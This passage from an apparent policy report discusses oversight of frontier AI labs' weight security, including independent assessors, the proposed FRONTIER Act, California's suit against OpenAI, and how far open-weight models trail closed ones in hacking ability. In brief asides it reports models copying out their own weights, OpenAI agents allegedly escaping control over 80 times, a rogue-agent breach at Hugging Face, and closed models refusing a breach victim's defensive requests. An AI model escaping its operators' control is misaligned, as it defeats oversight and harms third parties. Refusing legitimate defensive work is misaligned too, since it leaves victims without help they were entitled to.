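| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI can also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
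| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would, apart from the restricted subjects | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to use what staff told it |

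OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November terms fell well short of this, because none of the four assessors had access to the company's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there was no standard yet for such arrangements and that it expected to deepen them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

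Anthropic's terms are better on paper, but the public still has to take a good deal on trust. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the report, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removals and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, the evaluators had no right to reveal redactions independently.

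Redaction is a bigger problem in security reports, because the evidence may help a thief as well as a competitor. The public can't expect to read about a lab's unfixed weaknesses. A regulator therefore needs the full report, but neither company's arrangement gives the regulator a right to it.

The announced work is almost entirely about how models behave. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Goodfire analysing models during training, METR examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. At Anthropic, the biosecurity group SecureBio is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and assess whether they act as intended. METR's remit at Anthropic covers the company's practices and incidents, so it could include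 weight security, but none of the announcements describes a test of whether a spy could copy the weights. Checks on a model's behaviour help against one kind of theft, in which the model copies out its own weights.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away its access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its conditions for evaluators, who shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The equity rule doesn't cover social ties, and Anthropic still chooses which evaluators get access.

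Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company, because banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate. METR's six people would spend most of their time keeping up if they read everything an employee can see. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week, and Krell would also rather have the six than nobody. The more important difference from banks is that Anthropic can ask METR's team to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

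### Licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of private checks. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own published plan. The very largest would also need a licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, to assess their safeguards.

To get a licence, an assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for measuring a lab's safeguards. The Under Secretary of Commerce would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest, including rules on reporting where an assessor's money comes from. The developer hires the assessor and so presumably pays it. The U.S. House of Representatives text forbids a developer and its yearly auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars any payment that depends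 on the audit's result. It doesn't apply those two rules to licensed assessors, who have much more influence, though Congress could add them in one sentence.

The Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's licence if its plan was misleading, if the assessor departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if technology made its methods obsolete. An assessor can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy, and the developer failed to act. This exception gives assessors a strong reason to write down what they find.

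The bill allows people to sue assessors only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they must prove it with clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost money in an attack that used a stolen model could not sue an assessor that had carelessly approved the lab's defences. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But this immunity is very broad, and a careless assessor would risk losing almost nothing except its licence.

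An assessor would report at least every six months, to the official and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the report first. The assessor would have seven days to judge the developer's response to any weakness it found. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the official its own account and publish a redacted version of the assessor's report. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the assessor would have to report that within seven days. If it thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to confirm that a lab had fixed a flaw. Nobody had checked this for OpenAI's monitoring system when METR and Redwood published their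 summary.

The test that assessors would apply is badly suited to security. Under it, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A lab with weak defences could therefore pass because its model was very useful, even though better security would have cost little and would not have reduced the benefits. Assessors should have to judge separately whether the lab could stop the attackers that the law names.

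### Private assessors or government inspectors

Federal inspectors already visit laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens, and they could visit AI labs too. The main argument for using private assessors instead is that the government would have trouble hiring enough inspectors. Even 20 inspectors for each of five labs would take 100 people, more than three times CAISI's whole staff in July. Private firms can pay more, hire faster, and take on foreign specialists who would struggle to get government jobs.

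Government inspectors can get classified information more easily than private assessors can. An inspector with a security clearance can learn from intelligence agencies which labs foreign spies are targeting and how, then look for those weaknesses. The government can also clear private assessors, as it does employees of defence contractors, but that takes time and would exclude most foreign staff. Government inspections also carry a risk, because the inspectors' reports would show attackers a lab's weaknesses if they were stolen. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken its background-check records on more than 21 million people.

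Both kinds of inspector can have conflicts of interest. A private assessor that depends on a lab's fees has a reason to be lenient, and it may hope to sell the lab other services. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the company and slightly more for other work. Government officials don't need a lab's fees, but some agencies buy its models. The Pentagon was also in open dispute with Anthropic this year, and a government in such a dispute could use an inspection to punish the company.

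Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a different way of choosing and paying auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally picked and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck part of their work. The auditors assigned this way reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A lab's security is much harder to measure than smokestack emissions, but an auditor picked and paid by the lab would have the same incentive to report favorably.

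The most promising arrangement would combine the two. The regulator would collect fees from the labs, assign each one a licensed private assessor, and rotate the assessors every few years. A small government team with clearances would recheck a few randomly chosen findings and run the simulated attacks that imitate foreign states. The July bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration, so Congress would mostly be extending a provision it had drafted.

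### How to recognise compliance on paper

Checking that a lab follows its published plan is of little use if the plan is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a study by SaferAI, rated the plans of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each criterion from 0% (the plan doesn't mention it) to 100%. One researcher first scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. The median plan scored 18% overall. A plan that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

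The scores for measures against theft varied more than those for any other kind of safeguard:

| Company | Security measures | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 33% |
| Meta | 10% | 21% |
| xAI | 0% | 16% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% |

The researchers rated what each plan promised, not what the company did, so these figures don't show that Amazon's weights are safer than Anthropic's. Amazon's plan had nearly three pages on security and named its encryption standards, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". A regulator could check whether Amazon uses the encryption it named, but could do almost nothing with xAI's statement. On a separate criterion, how strong security had to be, the Emirati company G42 scored highest, with 90%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped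 to write G42's plan.

The ratings are also becoming outdated. They cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and Google has published a new framework since then. But an inspector should still look for the weaknesses the study found.

Vague wording is the easiest problem to spot. Most of the labs' plans used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who could make the final decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both left themselves room to judge their safeguards against what competitors were doing. If every lab has such a clause, one lab's lapse can lower the standard for all of them.

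A change to a promise deserves more suspicion when it comes shortly before the promise would bind the lab. xAI's draft plan contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and the final plan in August left them out. xAI also released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised.

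Anthropic has faced a similar accusation. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. Claude Opus 4 reached the third in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the company still hadn't done everything it had promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old commitment, and that the current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. That policy didn't contain the detailed warning tests that the 2023 version had called for. The revision came seven months before Claude Opus 4, so it looks less like a last-minute attempt to avoid a commitment than Anthropic's narrowing of its insider standard in May 2025 does.

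Labs need to correct bad rules, so a law could let a lab weaken a commitment, but only for models it had not yet begun to train. The lab would also have to mark the change clearly in a public log.

An audit can be a formality. Warning signs include a report that lists only policies and interviews, an auditor who never examined the lab's computers directly, and a weakness marked as fixed only because the lab said so. The July FRONTIER Act would make these signs easier to notice by requiring the yearly auditor to describe its methods and what it reviewed. The bill would also let a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on its premises. Those are sensible precautions against leaks, but they could make it hard for an auditor to defend an unwelcome finding later.

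### Penalties and people who speak up

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents without waiting for a new federal law. He relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community, rather than on rules written for AI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, which comes close to accusing the company of breaking its published commitments.

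OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had found, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The fines look small. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, although it could count many more violations if it treated every misled customer separately. More importantly, Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

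The case also shows how little a regulator may learn if it can only ask questions after the damage is done. Bonta opened a formal investigation and issued a subpoena in September. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. A standing right to inspect would have avoided much of this argument. The July FRONTIER Act bill would impose daily fines on a very large developer that refused to give its assessor access. SB 53 also provides for fines, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a company violating its own plan.

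Employees often know about a weakness long before an inspector does. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer outside those jobs who found model weights on a laptop would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal acts, so it may not help if the lab never promised to keep weights off laptops, because storing them there might then be legal.

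The July FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers. It would let anyone, including a lab employee, report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but it would not stop the lab from firing an employee it identified as the source. Congress could add protection against such firing and extend it to contractors, who run some of the riskiest tests.

A law should also let any employee talk privately to a licensed assessor, and make the assessor responsible for keeping the company's secrets. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI may want this to prevent leaks, but it means that if an engineer off the list were worried about a badly guarded server, OpenAI would find out before the engineer could explain the problem to the assessor. California's complaint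 accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety.

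## What the rules cost and how much time they buy

Even a lab that passes every inspection can't keep an ability to itself for good, because other developers can train models that do the same things. Some of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once an open-weight model can hack as well as a closed model, whose weights the lab keeps secret, stealing the closed one gives a thief no extra hacking ability. Security rules therefore buy time, and how much depends on how far closed models are ahead of open-weight ones.

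### How far behind open-weight models are

On 16 July, a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, with the weights due within days. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview in April. These counts are too small to show which model is better, but K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 22 for Mythos Preview. K3 never got full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

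The security firm Semgrep found that GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, was slightly better than Anthropic's coding tool at spotting one common kind of access flaw. Semgrep's Drew Dennison said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that finding flaws had never been the impressive part. Dennison said of turning them into working exploits, "Nothing open-weight is close to that."

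That was in July. By late October Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was turning Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic reported a cost of about $2,000 each for similar work by Mythos Preview, though the tasks differed. Still, less than seven months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model with a similar skill.

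Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches much the same figure using an index of hacking ability. AISI found a shorter lag on 70 narrow hacking tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI found a lag of four to seven months when simulated networks are included, down from six to ten for most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months.

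Public tests may make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks of various abilities and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. A real network is more like a private test, because developers can't tune a model to it in advance.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot introduced in October, suggests a shorter lead. It scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, against 54.4 for GLM-5.3, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. By early December it also led the open-weight models on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Taken together, the evidence seems to support a lead of five to eight months, with eight months for the hardest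 work.

The lead is longer over people who can't afford much hardware. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. This holds back a lone hobbyist but won't hold back a ransomware gang that can rent servers.

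### How much time Moonshot's filter added

Moonshot tried to lengthen the lead by removing cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, and a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. The precautions therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

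The filter set Moonshot back by only about 17 days. The previous Kimi scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Without the filter, Moonshot would have gained 57.5 points in about 100 days, and it gave up 9.5 of them. The true delay is probably longer, because the last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the material that was filtered out. ITHome's table lists another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7 on the same test, so one company's restraint doesn't limit its competitors.

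In October China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. If the final rules stop Chinese companies from posting the weights of capable hacking models online, the American labs' lead will last longer, though people inside China may still have the models.

### What a theft is worth

Suppose open-weight models match a restricted model eight months after the lab finishes training it. A thief who copies the weights in month 2 has six months' advantage over people who wait for the download, and one who copies them in month 8 has none. For a lag of *L* months and a theft in month *t*, the advantage is

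max(0, *L* − *t*)

Protection matters most at the beginning, often before the public has heard of the model. A lab that finishes its new vault six months into an eight-month period protects the model for only the last two months.

But labs don't stop at one model. If the lab finishes a stronger one every three months, and each takes eight months to match, a theft of everything in month 8 looks like this:

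| Model | Finished | Matched by open-weight models | Thief's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 8 | None |
| B | Month 3 | Month 11 | 3 months |
| C | Month 6 | Month 14 | 6 months |

A thief who steals the newest model at a random time gets one that is, on average, a month and a half old, so the average advantage is six and a half months. An intruder who stays in the network can take every new model on the day the lab finishes it. The company therefore always has a duty to guard its newest weights, although that duty can reasonably end for each model once it is old.

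The newsletter Interconnects says open-weight developers are in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Open-weight models also trail in hacking. The open-weight K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench and 20.7 on the harder ExploitGym, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100 and 42.4. Open-weight models had nearly reached the abilities that caused alarm in April, but by then Astra had surpassed those abilities.

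The example assumes the thief keeps the weights private. If the thief published them, every attacker would get the ability at once and defenders would lose whatever remained of the eight months.

It also treats the lag as fixed, but the labs' own security affects how long the lag is. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* judges that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, and that this explains only part of the model's strength. If so, better defences against distillation would lengthen the lead over everyone who downloads the resulting model.

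Extra time helps only if defenders use it, and by November maintainers had patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. At that rate, some of the money for tighter lab security might protect more people if it paid for patches instead.

### Slower research, higher bills and fewer people

The clearest figure for lost time is the delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Amodei gave both security and alignment as reasons but did not say how much of the delay was for security. Six weeks is about a fifth of a lead of six and a half months, although the company may lose that time only once if the same work protects its later models.

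Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the weights. Suppose it cuts the chance of a theft by ten percentage points, and a theft would give the thief a six-and-a-half-month advantage. The expected advantage to thieves then falls by 0.65 months, while the lab and its customers wait 1.4 months longer. The delay is worthwhile if a month of a hostile state's exclusive use does at least a little over twice as much harm as a month without the new model. That condition is fairly easy to meet for a model that can take over hardened networks. The ten-point figure is doubtful, because nobody has measured how much any control lowers the chance of theft by a state.

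Few public figures exist for what the rules cost, and most cover small items. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment under its certification scheme for contractors costs a little over $100,000 across three years, not counting the controls themselves. That is a trivial sum for a frontier lab. Slower work is a much larger burden. Under the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, outside data has to stay in a separate area until software and people have checked it. If such rules took up 5% of researchers' time, a lab would lose about 18 days a year. Other labs under the same law would lose that time too, but foreign competitors would not.

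Rules based on nationality could burden labs more than all their physical security measures. The think tank MacroPolo found that about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, but a ban on the rest would send some of them to the competitors the rule is meant to hold back. Individual vetting drives away fewer people. Still, the strictest tiers in the SL5 draft involve interviews, close monitoring and restrictions that continue after an employee leaves, and an engineer with several job offers may well choose a company without these requirements.

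Outside scientists lose access as well. Researchers who study how a model works internally need to read its weights, and under the SL5 draft they could read those of the most dangerous models only inside the locked enclaves. A university group could study an open-weight model instead, which is good enough for many questions but not for finding out whether a particular frontier model deceives its developer. Evaluators who work inside the company can investigate that if the law gives them a right to enter the enclave.

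Much of the cost is fixed, which makes it harder for new companies to bear. A security programme that costs $50 million a year takes 1% of the budget of a lab that spends $5 billion a year, but half the budget of one that spends $100 million. Applying the rules only to labs that spend above a threshold spares small firms this cost but leaves their models less well guarded. A company about to cross the threshold still faces a sudden rise in costs, which legislators could soften by phasing in the controls or by letting several small labs share a certified data centre.

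Large companies might even benefit from the rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, warned that Amodei's wider proposals could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Companies could misuse a security certificate in the same way if the public took it as proof that the model itself was safe.

### Whether restrictions push people towards less governed models

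Gomes argues that restrictions push people towards tools with less oversight, citing a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned AI tools.

Companies have moved towards open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many models, Chinese models handled 4.5% of business use in early 2025 and 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Price probably explains much of this shift. Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Fable 5, according to the same article. A duty to guard weights doesn't stop anyone from using a closed model, so it would add to the shift only if it made closed models more expensive or delayed their release. Limits on who may use a model do exclude some customers,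 but Gomes accepts that monitored services with subsidised access would keep more people where someone can supervise them.

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports David Sacks's argument that, given the Chinese models' progress, the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation. thezvi mocks the version of this argument in which the labs should release a more dangerous model because one dangerous model is already out. The mockery is fair when applied to model weights, because a half-year lead is worth protecting.

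Restricting open-weight models would meet much stronger resistance. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House suggested that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Within about a week, 235 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and eventually Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against limits on open models. A security duty avoids most of that resistance because it covers only weights that a developer chooses to keep private.

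The best evidence that restrictions hurt defenders comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. While OpenAI's models were in its systems, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware crews can. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits support Papadatos, since an attacker could use them before users had an update to install.

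Both of them have a point, but the refusals at Hugging Face came from filters against misuse, not from locked-up weights. A lab could keep its weights locked up and still help a company under attack if it had verified the company's security team beforehand. Few victims will have time to apply for special access during a break-in.

### Who holds the strongest models

Gomes also worries about the concentration of power. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those countries have centres that offer AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. For most other countries, downloaded weights are the only way to run a strong model without a foreign company's permission. If the best hacking models stay inside a few American companies, those companies and their government decide whose networks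 get repaired first, and could also use the models to attack others.

In @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to the shutdown of Fable 5 in June, which cut off American customers too, and argues that users need the freedom to leave any one supplier. Nobody else can switch off a model that runs on the user's own machines.

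Weaker security would not help those users. The labs already keep their weights private for commercial reasons, and a successful theft would most likely give them to a foreign intelligence service, which would have little reason to share them with Brazilian hospitals. Some controls also limit the labs' own leaders. If copying a model takes two people and leaves a record, a chief executive can't quietly give it to a friend or a ministry. Secrecy about what the models can do and who gets to use them does concentrate power, but a law can require labs to publish both while keeping the weights private.

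The objection is much harder to answer at the highest security level. An isolated model has no outside customers, and its operators may need government vetting, so a company and one government could share a hacking tool that nobody else could examine. The isolation that prevents theft would also hide misuse. Any law that requires such isolation should give independent inspectors the right to enter the facility and to report how the model is used to someone other than the agencies that use it.
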